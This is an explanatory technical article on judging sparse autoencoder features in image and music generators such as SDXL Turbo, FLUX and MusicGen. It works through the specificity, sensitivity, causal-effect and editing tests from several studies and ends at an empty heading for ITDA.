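# Judging the quality of sparse autoencoder features in image, video and music generators without a ground truth

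## Sparse autoencoders in image and music generators, and the missing ground truth

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each snapshot of a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of thousands. Researchers developed the technique mainly on language models and then applied it to image and music generators, where some features seem to represent things people recognise, such as a hat, a brush texture or a harpsichord. But nobody has a ground truth, meaning a list of the features that such a generator really uses, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found the right ones.

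### How the generators work

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. In training, random noise of varying strength goes into real images and the network has to predict that noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process out of pixels: an encoder first shrinks each image to a much smaller grid of numbers, and the network works on a noisy version of the grid, $z_t$. It learns by minimising

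$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of it, $t$ the noise level and $y$ the text prompt.

Generation reverses this process, starting from a grid of pure noise. In each denoising step, the network estimates the noise and the program removes part of it. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which let every position in the grid draw on an encoding of the prompt's words. After the last step, a decoder turns the clean grid into pixels. The generation seed fixes the random starting grid, so one prompt with ten seeds gives ten different pictures. Older diffusion models needed 25 to 1,000 steps, while SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of the open model Stable Diffusion XL, needs one to four.

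Autoregressive music generators work more like language models. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) introduced MusicGen, which uses an audio codec that splits sound into 50 frames a second. The codec encodes each frame as four tokens, one from each of four codebooks of 2,048 entries. The first codebook encodes a rough version of the sound, and each later one encodes the remaining error. A transformer predicts the next tokens from all the earlier ones and picks at random among the more likely candidates. Thirty seconds of music takes 1,500 steps. MusicGen doesn't change a token after generating it, unlike a diffusion model, which revises the whole image at every step.

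### Splitting the activity into features

As either kind of network runs, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every position in the grid or moment in the music. Researchers train an SAE on many of these vectors without changing the generator.

Researchers must choose where in the model to read activations. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, took four of the eleven blocks through which the prompt enters SDXL Turbo and recorded what each block adds (its output minus its input). One image gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers per block, and 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million vectors. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, read MusicGen's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its contribution, at five depths. Xu, Zhang and colleagues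 (2026), in *D-Scope*, did the same for diffusion transformers, image generators built from transformer blocks throughout. A feature is therefore specific to one layer and one way of reading it, and the next layer may yield quite different features.

The SAEs for SDXL Turbo and MusicGen use a rule that goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*: keep only the $k$ highest activities. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to language models as large as GPT-4. For an activation vector $x$ it reads

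$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The resulting entries of $z$ are the features' activations. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder direction, and the columns make up the dictionary. The vector $b$ is a learned offset. The loss $L$ measures how far the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is from the original. Instead of using TopK, older SAEs add to the loss a penalty on the sum of the activations.

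For example, let $x = (4, 6)$, $b = (1, 1)$ and $k = 1$. The dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same three as its rows. Subtracting the offset $b$ from $x$ gives (3, 5). The scores are 3, 5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, so TopK keeps the third feature and $z = (0, 0, 5.8)$. The decoder returns 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4.48, 5.64). The loss is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36, about 1% of the squared length of (3, 5). Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce this error over millions of vectors.

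Some features almost entirely stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died this way when they did nothing to prevent it. They cut the share to 7% in their largest SAE by using a better initialization and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

If the toy case allows two features to fire and the dictionary holds only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations 3 and 5 rebuild $x$ exactly. Any other pair of perpendicular directions of length one would also rebuild it exactly, with its own activations. If (1, 0) meant "straw", (0, 1) meant "hat" and (0.6, 0.8) meant "straw hat", this dictionary would represent the activity as two things, while one containing (0.6, 0.8) could represent it as a single thing at nearly the same loss.

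Sparsity narrows the choice of dictionary. If most examples use only a few of the true directions, a rotated dictionary would need more directions per example, so the data favor a preferred set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives this explanation but notes that classical results on sparse recovery assume a fixed dictionary and a correct model of the data, while an SAE has to learn both dictionary and encoder from the activity of a nonlinear network. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could place a direction next to every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly, yet have no structure.

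How much this matters in practice is something Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, could measure, because they made up the features themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and produced artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. Their SAEs got the correct dictionary size and the correct sparsity. To score reconstruction they used explained variance,

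$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always answering with the mean. With a few common features and a long tail of rare ones, as in real models, all four SAE designs reached about 0.71. Three of them had recovered 7–9% of the true features. TopK did best with 43%, and even there the finds were almost all frequent features.

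That is mildly good news for the image and music work that relies on TopK. But the 43% came under conditions that researchers don't have with a real generator, including data that truly were sparse sums of fixed directions. Real image SAEs can also look excellent on reconstruction alone. One in *D-Scope* explains 99.97% of the variance with 1.5% of its features in use. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, treats the balance of sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient".

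A real generator has no known list of true features to compare a sparse autoencoder's features with. Generators are trained to predict noise or the next token, and this training doesn't label their internal directions. Captions and prompts can't supply the labels, because they describe the output without identifying the internal variables that produced it. Even the premise that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions is a hypothesis, known as the superposition hypothesis.

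### When there was a list: GAN Dissection

Earlier work on image generators did start from a list of concepts, such as table, tree and sofa. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied what individual units respond to in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass. They enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image, kept the region above a threshold, and compared it with the regions that a segmentation model had labelled as each concept. Their score, intersection over union, is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables of many colours, shapes and viewpoints with a score of 0.34.

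A unit that is active where trees appear need not cause the trees, so Bau and colleagues tested sets of units by switching them off and on. Turning off 20 units removed most of the people or curtains from generated conference rooms, but only shrank tables and chairs. Turning off 20 units that people had flagged for visual glitches reduced a standard measure of distance from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, they turned off 20 random units, which left the distance at 43.17.

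The method's weakness was that it could find only the 336 object classes, 29 object parts and 25 materials that the segmentation model could label. In a check on 512 units of a living-room generator, human annotators agreed on a word for 201 units, and the automatic method had a confident label for 154 of those. One of the other 47 fired on letterboxing, the white stripes above and below some images, which the segmentation model had no label for. An SAE finds features without a predefined list, which is much of its appeal, but this also means there is no ground truth to check those features against.

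### Specificity, sensitivity, causal effect and repeatability

Suppose the images that most strongly activate an SAE feature all show straw hats. Calling it a "straw hat feature" could still be wrong in several ways.

Specificity is how much the examples that activate a feature have in common. Researchers usually judge it from the images or clips that activate the feature most strongly, but these can mislead. In *GAN Dissection*, annotators labeled one unit "sofa" from its top 20 images, but across 1,000 images the unit activated mostly on ceilings.

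Sensitivity measures the reverse, which is how reliably the feature fires when a straw hat is present. It depends as much on the feature's name as on the feature itself. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still received a high automatic score. The feature misses most cases of "stop", though it might miss few under a narrower name.

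Researchers measure a feature's causal effect by steering, which means adding its decoder direction to the activations during generation, or subtracting it, and observing what changes in the output. What a feature fires on can differ from what it causes, because the encoder determines when it fires and the decoder direction determines what it adds. A feature that has no effect in one image may still have one in another. In *GAN Dissection*, the same 20 "door" units produced doors on buildings but not in the sky or on trees.

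A finding is repeatable if it returns after a change that ought not to matter, and the term is used for three different changes. One is the training seed. This test retrains the SAE on the same generator from another random start and checks whether the new dictionary contains the hat feature. Korznikov and colleagues list high sensitivity to the seed among the known faults of SAEs. Singh and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They found a "distorted rock" feature in three separate SAEs at the same layer of MusicGen, though those SAEs differed in their settings and the match was judged by inspection.

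Changing the generation seed changes the noise but keeps the SAE and the prompt fixed, so a hat feature should fire again if a hat appears again. Xu and colleagues average their steering scores over three generation seeds, which guards against a lucky image but doesn't test whether the features would reappear after retraining. Changing the prompt varies the wording and the scene. A feature that responds to a hat on a farmer should also respond to hats on a market stall. Features could be consistent across noise and prompts and still differ after another training run, so any claim that they are "stable" needs to specify whether the training run, the generation seed or the prompt was varied.

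### Why pictures are harder to score than words

Language-model SAEs face the same questions, but their features are easier to evaluate because the evaluator can read the token on which a feature fires and the tokens around it. A photograph of a straw hat also contains a face, a beach, strong sunlight and a particular crop. If the ten images that activate a feature most strongly all show both a hat and a beach, the feature could represent either one. Each image also produces many activations. With ten active features at each of 256 positions, one SDXL Turbo image can produce up to 2,560 per block. Each position corresponds to a patch of about 32 × 32 pixels in a 512 × 512 image, and a feature may fire on only a few patches, so comparing whole images mostly measures content outside those patches.

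Many visual and musical patterns, such as texture and layout, also lack convenient names. Surkov and colleagues found machine-written captions unsatisfactory for the SDXL Turbo blocks with subtler effects. In MusicGen, Singh and colleagues found features for wavering bell-like tones and for one instrument holding a single note, which listeners can hear but standard terminology barely covers. One music token lasts about 20 milliseconds, too short for a listener to make out anything, so they averaged each feature's activation over a whole clip, typically ten seconds long. A brief event can easily get lost in that average.

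Changing one thing at a time is also harder in images than in text. An experimenter can replace "striped" with "plain" in a sentence and leave every other word alone, but two photographs of birds, one with a striped belly and one without, will usually also differ in species, pose and light. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why vision SAEs rarely get a controlled test. It also notes that one concept may be spread over several features (feature splitting), in which case no single feature fits the label.

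### Judge models

People could settle many of these questions by looking or listening, but there are too many features to check this way. Singh and colleagues worked out that a single large SAE on MusicGen has 65,536 features. Even if only 1% of them fired, listening to ten ten-second clips for each would take about 18 hours. Most studies therefore use another model to judge the features.

OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images to turn images and texts into vectors in one shared space, with matching pairs close together. The cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a similarity score between two images or between an image and a label.

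SigLIP does the same job but is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Xu and colleagues use its successor, SigLIP 2, to compare image patches with a text query such as "red dress".

CLAP, the counterpart for sound, places audio clips and descriptions in a common space. Copet and colleagues used it to score how well generated music fits its description. Singh and colleagues use it to score feature labels, and acknowledge that this has significant limitations.

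A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures, so it can propose a name for a feature as well as rate one. GPT-4o has done this for SDXL Turbo, and Gemini, which also accepts sound, has done it for MusicGen.

All of these judge models share the label list's problem to a lesser degree, because their scores can only reflect distinctions the models have learned. They can also make mistakes on unusual pictures. When Bau and colleagues ran their segmentation model on bedrooms from a weaker GAN, it gave the distorted images labels such as "sky" and "ground". Strong steering can also distort images, so a judge model's score on a heavily steered picture may be unreliable for the same reason.

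## Image similarity, captions and edits as tests of features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues used CLIP to score most of their tests of SDXL Turbo's features. They first posted the work in 2024, and NeurIPS published an extended version in 2025. Some of the tests score individual features for specificity, sensitivity and causal effect. A later benchmark, RIEBench, moves groups of features from one image into another and scores the edited image.

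### Four blocks and their dictionaries

SDXL Turbo's network is a U-net, which shrinks the grid of numbers in stages and then enlarges it again. Surkov and colleagues switched off the eleven transformer blocks that bring in the prompt, one at a time, and kept the four with the largest effects on the image: down.2.1 on the shrinking side, mid.0 at the bottom, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on the enlarging side.

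They later tested this choice of blocks with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, which is 0 for identical images. Averaged over 20 prompts, switching off one of the four chosen blocks changed the image by 0.345 to 0.521, while switching off any of the other seven changed it by at most 0.281. But switching off some of the network's convolutional blocks, for which nobody had trained an SAE, changed it by up to 0.851. The four SAEs therefore cover only part of what shapes an image.

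Each dictionary has 5,120 features, four times the length of the activation vector, and none were dead at the end of training. The picture galleries and caption-based scores come from the first working SAEs, which used a sparsity of $k = 10$. The tests across denoising steps and RIEBench used $k = 160$, so the study's caption scores and editing scores come from different dictionaries.

The table compares removing a block altogether with replacing its contribution by the SAE's reconstruction at $k = 10$.

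| Block | Apparent role | LPIPS, block removed | Explained variance | LPIPS, block reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 0.512 | 73.7% | 0.258 |
| mid.0 | unclear, more abstract | 0.345 | 58.8% | 0.163 |
| up.0.0 | local detail | 0.395 | 64.2% | 0.162 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture, style | 0.521 | 67.1% | 0.145 |

The SAE for down.2.1 explains the most variance, yet its reconstruction changes the picture most, about half as much as deleting the block does. The comparison is rough because the reconstructions used a different set of 100 prompts, but the quarter of the variance that the SAE misses clearly matters to the image. Surkov and colleagues call the deviations minor, but they still kept these deviations out of their steering experiments. They did this by adding a feature's decoder direction to the original activations, which left the rest of the block's output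 unchanged.

### From one denoising step to twenty-five

Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs only on one-step generation, in which SDXL Turbo goes from pure noise to an image in a single pass. With more steps, most activations come from partly denoised images, which were absent from the training data. Surkov and colleagues applied the $k = 160$ SAEs without retraining to four-step SDXL Turbo and to 20-step SDXL, the model from which SDXL Turbo was distilled. Explained variance stayed high throughout both processes.

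High explained variance means that the old dictionary can still reconstruct the new activations, but it doesn't show that a feature keeps its meaning. One check on meaning compared the feature activations at each step with those at the step before. Their cosine similarity rose quickly and stayed high for most of the process. But small changes between neighbouring steps can add up to a large change overall. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so five such changes in the same direction would bring the similarity between the first and last steps to about zero.

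The steering examples provide more direct evidence. Feature 4977 in up.0.1 adds tiger stripes, including in 25-step SDXL, on a pirate's face as well as on a cat. Intervening at every step changes the picture a lot, while starting at step 10 or 15 preserves more of the original. Features in up.0.1 also start to take effect later in the process than those in down.2.1, which fits the idea that composition is determined before texture.

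At each step SDXL normally runs the network twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. If the same feature is added to both runs, its effects largely cancel, and a tester who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the feature has no causal effect. Surkov and colleagues found no visible stripes in that case, even at twice the strength that worked when they added the feature only to the run with the prompt. They got the best results by adding it to that run and subtracting it from the other.

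They also report results on FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer. For this model they trained a new SAE on the activations of layer 18, with 12,288 features and $k = 20$, rather than reusing the SDXL one. Its features were learned from one-step images but also worked in four-step Schnell and in the related 25-step model FLUX dev.

### Specificity as image similarity

To score specificity, Surkov and colleagues took the 5% of images on which a feature fired most strongly and drew ten of them at random. CLIP turned each image into a vector $v_i$, and the score is the average similarity of the 45 possible pairs:

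$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

A sample from the top 5% represents the feature better than the ten most extreme images would, but it still leaves out how the feature behaves at lower activations.

The average for down.2.1 was 0.76. Ten random images scored 0.57, and images generated from one and the same prompt scored 0.89. These two figures mark the useful range, so it makes sense to rescale the result:

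$$\frac{0.76 - 0.57}{0.89 - 0.57} = 0.59$$

On this scale, a set of images scores 0 if they are no more alike than random images and 1 if they are as alike as images from a single prompt. The block's individual neurons averaged 0.65 before rescaling and 0.25 after. Surkov and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The best PCA variant, with 50 components, reached 0.66 before rescaling and 0.28 after.

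| Block | SAE features | Neurons | SAE features, rescaled | Neurons, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The raw scores mean little without their baselines. In the first version of the study, the same test gave 0.71 for down.2.1, 0.50 for random images and 0.89 for images that share a prompt. The score for the features rose by 0.05 in the later version, which looks like an improvement, but the score for random images rose by 0.07 and the shared-prompt score stayed the same. On a scale where random images score 0 and images that share a prompt score 1, the older result is 0.54, close to the newer one.

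SAE features score higher than neurons in all four blocks, and chance can't explain the gap. Each average covers 1,280 features, so the margin of error for down.2.1 is about 0.006. The test is good at comparing dictionaries but much weaker at judging a single feature, because individual scores vary widely. Feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and scores for sets of random images vary almost as much. If both follow a bell curve, about one in six features in down.2.1 scores below 0.66, roughly the average for neurons, and about one in six sets of random images scores above it.

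The score also underrates some kinds of feature, because CLIP compares whole images. Feature 4955 in up.0.1 fires on a wild dog lying in grass, a woman in a leopard-print top and a footstool covered in animal print. A person who saw only the active patches would see the same pattern each time and would probably call the feature very specific, but CLIP compares full pictures of an animal, a woman and a piece of furniture. Features that fire on a small part of an object have the same problem. In their slides, Surkov and colleagues describe two features of up.0.0 as glass stems and roof edges, which each take up little of the picture. Down.2.1 may therefore lead the other blocks partly because the score suits composition features better.

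A high specificity score doesn't show what the images have in common, so it can't settle which name for a feature is right. Feature 1 of down.2.1 fires on kitchens with an island and bar stools. GPT-4o named it "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", the slides call it kitchen tables, and EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's website, calls it kitchen islands.

### Captions from GPT-4o

The tests of sensitivity and causal effect require a name for each feature, so Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o write the names. They generated images from 50,000 random prompts and showed GPT-4o a series for each feature. The series began with five images on which the feature was inactive, as a reference, continued with nine on which its activation rose from about 10% to about 90% of its maximum, and ended with the five on which it activated most strongly. GPT-4o also received "coldmaps" of the activating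 images, which are copies with a white mask over the regions where the feature is weak or inactive. It wrote up to 400 words of reasoning and then a name of at most 15 words.

Many of the captions are concrete, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" or "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". Others, such as "Handling or manipulating various objects" and "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", are so broad that it is hard to say what could contradict them. The captions were good enough for further tests only in down.2.1, whose features often correspond to the things in a picture, so the other three dictionaries have no caption-based scores.

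The first check was the CLIP similarity between each caption and the feature's top 5% of images, which averaged 0.21. Random images scored 0.12 against the same captions, and images that SDXL Turbo generated from the captions scored 0.25, which serves as a ceiling. CLIP scores between a text and an image are generally much lower than those between two images. Rescaled in the same way as the specificity scores, the average similarity is (0.21 − 0.12)/(0.25 − 0.12) = 0.69.

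The caption test is easy to pass. GPT-4o wrote the captions from images on which the feature fired strongly, so the score mostly shows that it described them competently. Comparing against a random image also sets a low bar. "Eyewear" will fit the feature's images better than a random one even if the feature really responds to faces, since faces and glasses appear together. Detection scoring is a harder test because a judge model must use the caption to predict which new images will activate the feature.

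#### Sensitivity

To measure a feature's sensitivity, Surkov and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model to find the 100 prompts closest in meaning to the feature's caption from their set of 1.5 million. They ran SDXL Turbo on these prompts and counted how often the feature fired, repeating the count for three minimum areas over which it had to fire.

| Feature active on | Images matching the caption | Random baseline |
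|---|---|---|
| more than 0% of the image | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| more than 10% | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| more than 30% | 0.27 | 0.001 |

The large contrast with random images is the study's best evidence that the captions capture something about when features fire. The absolute values are harder to interpret. If a feature doesn't fire on 40 of 100 images, it may be missing its concept. But GPT-4o may also have chosen the wrong words, the nearest prompts may be about something slightly different, or SDXL Turbo may have failed to draw what the prompt described. Surkov and colleagues list bad captions and images that don't match their prompts as likely causes. As with the language-model feature for "stop", a narrower caption could raise the score without any change in the feature.

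The area thresholds are also harder to meet for features that represent small objects. The image has 256 positions, and the loosest threshold requires one active position, the middle one 26 and the strictest 77. A sunglasses feature would rarely cover 77 positions except in a close-up, while a kitchen feature could do so easily. The drop from 0.60 to 0.27 therefore partly reflects object size. TopK also limits where a feature can be active. With $k = 10$, a feature fires at a position only if it is among the ten strongest there, so other features can push it out on a crowded patch. The scores also vary widely between features, with a standard deviation of 0.32 at the loosest threshold.

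#### Causal effect

Surkov and colleagues isolated each feature's effect by giving SDXL Turbo an empty prompt and turning on only that feature. Features from down.2.1 produce recognisable pictures this way, and EPFL also offers these pictures as previews of the features. CLIP similarity between the pictures and GPT-4o's captions averaged 0.19, nearly as high as the 0.21 for the images that activate the features.

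GPT-4o wrote the captions without seeing the empty-prompt pictures, so this agreement is more informative than the first caption check. On average, what a feature fires on matches the pictures it produces fairly well, and this was not guaranteed. Adding a random direction of the same length to an empty prompt would have shown how much of the 0.19 comes from the features. The score has no such control, and the 0.12 for random images is only a substitute for one.

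The average can also hide features whose effect is broader than their examples suggest. Feature 2301 of down.2.1 fires on a man with white hair and red eyes, an animated man with a white beard, and a character with horns. Surkov and colleagues call it "evil" in the notes to their online demo, and they steered with it across whole images of other subjects, though these examples alone might suggest a feature for fantasy characters.

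### Texture, colour and place

The features of block up.0.1 seemed to affect texture and colour, so evaluating them required scores that didn't depend on captions. The texture score is the CLIP similarity between the picture a feature produces with an empty prompt and the single word "texture". Features of up.0.1 averaged 0.20, those of up.0.0 0.18, down.2.1 0.16 and mid.0 0.14, against 0.13 for random images. This order matches how the pictures look. But photographs from a standard collection of real textures scored only 0.18, less than the features of up.0.1. The score measures how close a picture comes to whatever CLIP associates with the word, and perhaps a flat, repetitive image with no object in it comes closest. Since steered images can outscore real textures, it can't be used to judge how good a texture is.

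The colour score works on pixels and needs no judge model. If $c_p$ is the colour of pixel $p$ and $a_p$ the feature's activation there, then

$$\bar c = \frac{\sum_p a_p\, c_p}{\sum_p a_p}, \qquad D = \frac{\sum_p a_p\,\|c_p - \bar c\|_1}{\sum_p a_p}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average colour of the places where the feature fires, over ten of its top images, and $D$ is the typical distance from that average. The distance is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue, so it can reach 3 × 255 = 765. A low $D$ means that the feature consistently fires on similar colours. The block up.0.1 had the lowest average $D$, 73.8. The other three blocks averaged between 84.7 and 86.3, compared with 90.7 for random images.

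The difference of about 14% supports the idea that up.0.1 handles colour, though only for features tied to one colour. Tiger stripes combine orange, black and white, so feature 4977 would score badly even though it is one of the clearest features in the block.

Surkov and colleagues then asked where in the picture a feature has its effect. They took images from a feature's top 5%, scaled its activation up or down, and measured how far the pixel colours moved, on the same scale of 0 to 765. They counted a pixel as inside the active area if its patch had a higher activation than half the patches in the image, and as outside if its patch had none. Each cell below gives the change inside, then the change outside. (The paper's caption has the order reversed, but only this reading agrees with its text.)

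| Block | Strength −10 | Strength −5 | Strength +5 | Strength +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 / 116 | 124 / 94 | 101 / 79 | 129 / 106 |
| mid.0 | 69 / 32 | 39 / 19 | 33 / 15 | 60 / 30 |
| up.0.0 | 105 / 38 | 78 / 24 | 64 / 23 | 89 / 37 |
| up.0.1 | 125 / 27 | 73 / 16 | 69 / 22 | 99 / 35 |

At strength −10, the change in up.0.1 is 4.7 times as large inside as outside. In down.2.1 the ratio is only 1.3, so an edit there alters most of the picture. This fits the block's role in setting the composition, but it makes down.2.1 poorly suited to changing one object and leaving the rest alone.

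The table is weaker evidence about individual features. Scaling a feature's activation changes the network only where the feature already fires, so the test itself partly accounts for the larger effect in those areas. A random direction added in the same places might also have a mostly local effect in up.0.1 and a wide one in down.2.1. Without that comparison, the numbers describe how far any change spreads from each block.

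### RIEBench

RIEBench, short for representation-based image editing benchmark, does without captions. Its prompts come from PIEBench, an existing test for image editors, in pairs that differ in one visual aspect. One pair is "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same sentence with "pig". The test tries to make the bunny more like the pig by moving features:

1. SDXL Turbo generates both images in four steps from the same generation seed. The pig image is the source of the features, and the bunny image is the target.
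2. A segmentation model, grounded SAM2, receives the words "pig" and "bunny" and marks where each animal is.
3. For every feature in the four blocks, the program averages the activation inside each mask, over positions and denoising steps, and ranks the features by how much more they contribute to the pig than to the bunny.
4. SDXL Turbo generates the bunny again. This time the program adds the features at the top of the ranking, with their activations from the pig, and subtracts those at the bottom, with their activations from the bunny. Every position in a mask gets the same change.
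5. CLIP measures how well the result fits the pig prompt, and LPIPS measures how far it has moved from the original bunny.

The ranking in the third step uses shares of the total activation. With $s^{\text{src}}_\rho$ and $s^{\text{tgt}}_\rho$ for the average activation of feature $\rho$ inside the source and target masks,

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s^{\text{src}}_\rho}{\sum_j s^{\text{src}}_j} - \frac{s^{\text{tgt}}_\rho}{\sum_j s^{\text{tgt}}_j}$$

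Suppose a snout feature makes up 8% of the activation in the pig and 1% in the bunny, while a long-ear feature makes up 1% in the pig and 6% in the bunny. Their scores are 0.07 and −0.05, so the program adds the snout and removes the long ears. A big-eye feature that is equally strong in both animals scores about 0 and stays as it is.

A good edit raises CLIP similarity a lot and LPIPS only a little. Moving more features, or moving them at greater strength, produces a curve of one measure against the other. Surkov and colleagues argue that the benchmark tests all three properties together, because a feature has to fire on the pig to make the ranking, change the image when added, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

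They covered nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. For each kind they prepared the first 50 examples and kept those where, judged by eye, both images matched their prompts and the masks fitted. That left 296 pairs, between 20 and 47 per kind. This check removes a problem with the sensitivity test, where a feature lost points if SDXL Turbo failed to draw something.

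The two baselines for the SAE features were the blocks' own neurons, ranked in nearly the same way as the features, and a simple form of activation steering that needs no dictionary. This steering adds the block's whole contribution from inside the source mask and subtracts its contribution from inside the target mask.

SAE features, neurons and steering performed about equally in most categories. Neurons did best at changing objects when larger changes to the picture were acceptable, while SAE features and steering both did better than neurons for content, colour, material and style. None of the three worked well for pose, which is unsurprising because the edit applies one uniform change across the mask and so discards the spatial arrangement that makes a pose. A typical failure when deleting an object was that it reappeared elsewhere in the picture, as could happen with a laptop removed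 from in front of a lion in a suit.

The SAE's clearest advantage is that edits require far fewer features than neurons. The tests transferred 40 to 640 of the 20,480 SAE features in the four blocks, compared with 12,800 to 204,800 neurons, the larger number being every neuron in those blocks. EPFL's interactive version, which uses the $k = 10$ SAEs, transfers 1 to 64 features. A person can look through 40 features to find the ones that carry the snout, but doing this with 12,800 neurons is impractical, and steering doesn't allow it because strength is the only setting. The evidence supports Surkov and colleagues' claim that SAE features allow "more finegrained transfer" than neurons or steering in this respect. Steering, which uses no SAE, produced edited images of about the same quality.

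There is a mathematical reason to expect that. If the program moved every feature, the total change would be

$$\sum_\rho \big(s^{\text{src}}_\rho - s^{\text{tgt}}_\rho\big)\, f_\rho \;\approx\; \overline{\Delta D}^{\,\text{src}} - \overline{\Delta D}^{\,\text{tgt}}$$

where $f_\rho$ is a feature's decoder direction and $\overline{\Delta D}$ the block's average contribution inside a mask. The right-hand side is the steering vector. The approximation holds for any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well, whether or not its features mean anything. With $k = 160$, at most 4 × 160 = 640 features fire at any one position across the four blocks, so the largest SAE setting probably comes close to plain steering. The settings with few features are the more telling ones. A comparison with the 40 best PCA directions would show whether the SAE's features carry an edit better than other compact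 descriptions of the same activity, but RIEBench compares them only with neurons and steering.

The benchmark did help distinguish the blocks. Features from up.0.0 were the most effective for adding, deleting and changing objects and details, and features from up.0.1 were the most effective for colour, background and style. On FLUX, neurons from layer 18 didn't noticeably raise the CLIP score in any category. SAE features did better with the same change added at all 39 layers from 18 to 56 than at layer 18 alone. A single-layer edit needed a very high strength to have any effect, and Surkov and colleagues suspect that this introduces more visual artifacts. A feature may therefore look weak or destructive in FLUX because of how the tester inserted it.

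## A vision-language model that names features and tests the names in FLUX.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, used one vision-language model both to name features and to check the names against images. GPT-4o had already written captions for SDXL Turbo's features, but the scoring there used CLIP and a search through prompts. Shabalin and colleagues studied FLUX.1 Schnell, the diffusion transformer on which Surkov and colleagues also ran RIEBench. The SAE they scored read the residual stream at layer 18, about halfway through the model's 12 billion parameters. It had 64,000 features, with $k = 64$, and its training used images that the model generated in a single step at 256 × 256 pixels.

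### Dead features and whitening

Their first SAEs explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of the features were dead. The extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead features made no difference. Fewer than 1,000 features remained active, though these seemed interpretable.

The cause was that a few dozen directions carry most of the variance in FLUX.1's residual stream, and an SAE is trained to reduce squared error. If the activations have a standard deviation of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, ignoring the first adds 100² = 10,000 to the average squared error, and ignoring the second adds 1. Training therefore concentrates on the high-variance directions. Features that point elsewhere rarely reach the top $k$, and the reconstruction loss only updates features that do.

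Shabalin and colleagues solved this by whitening the activations, which puts all directions on the same scale. If $w_i$ are the directions that PCA finds, each activation vector $x$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{w_i \cdot x - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation along direction $i$. The SAE learns to rebuild $\tilde{x}$, and the reverse transformation returns its output to the original scale. With whitening, fewer than 30% of the features were dead. Rescaling each coordinate of $x$ without first looking for new directions worked about as well, which makes sense because the largest variances lay along individual coordinates.

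High explained variance can hide a similar problem in an image encoder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2, where a single direction held 96% of the variance. The SAEs explained 98.7% of the total variance but left 34% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Whitening isn't always an improvement, though, because it also gives full weight to directions that may hardly matter to the model. When Delisle and Tan replaced language model activations with SAE reconstructions, Qwen-2.5-7B predicted text better with whitened SAEs than with ordinary ones, but GPT-2 did slightly worse.

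### ITDA, a dictionary made of data points

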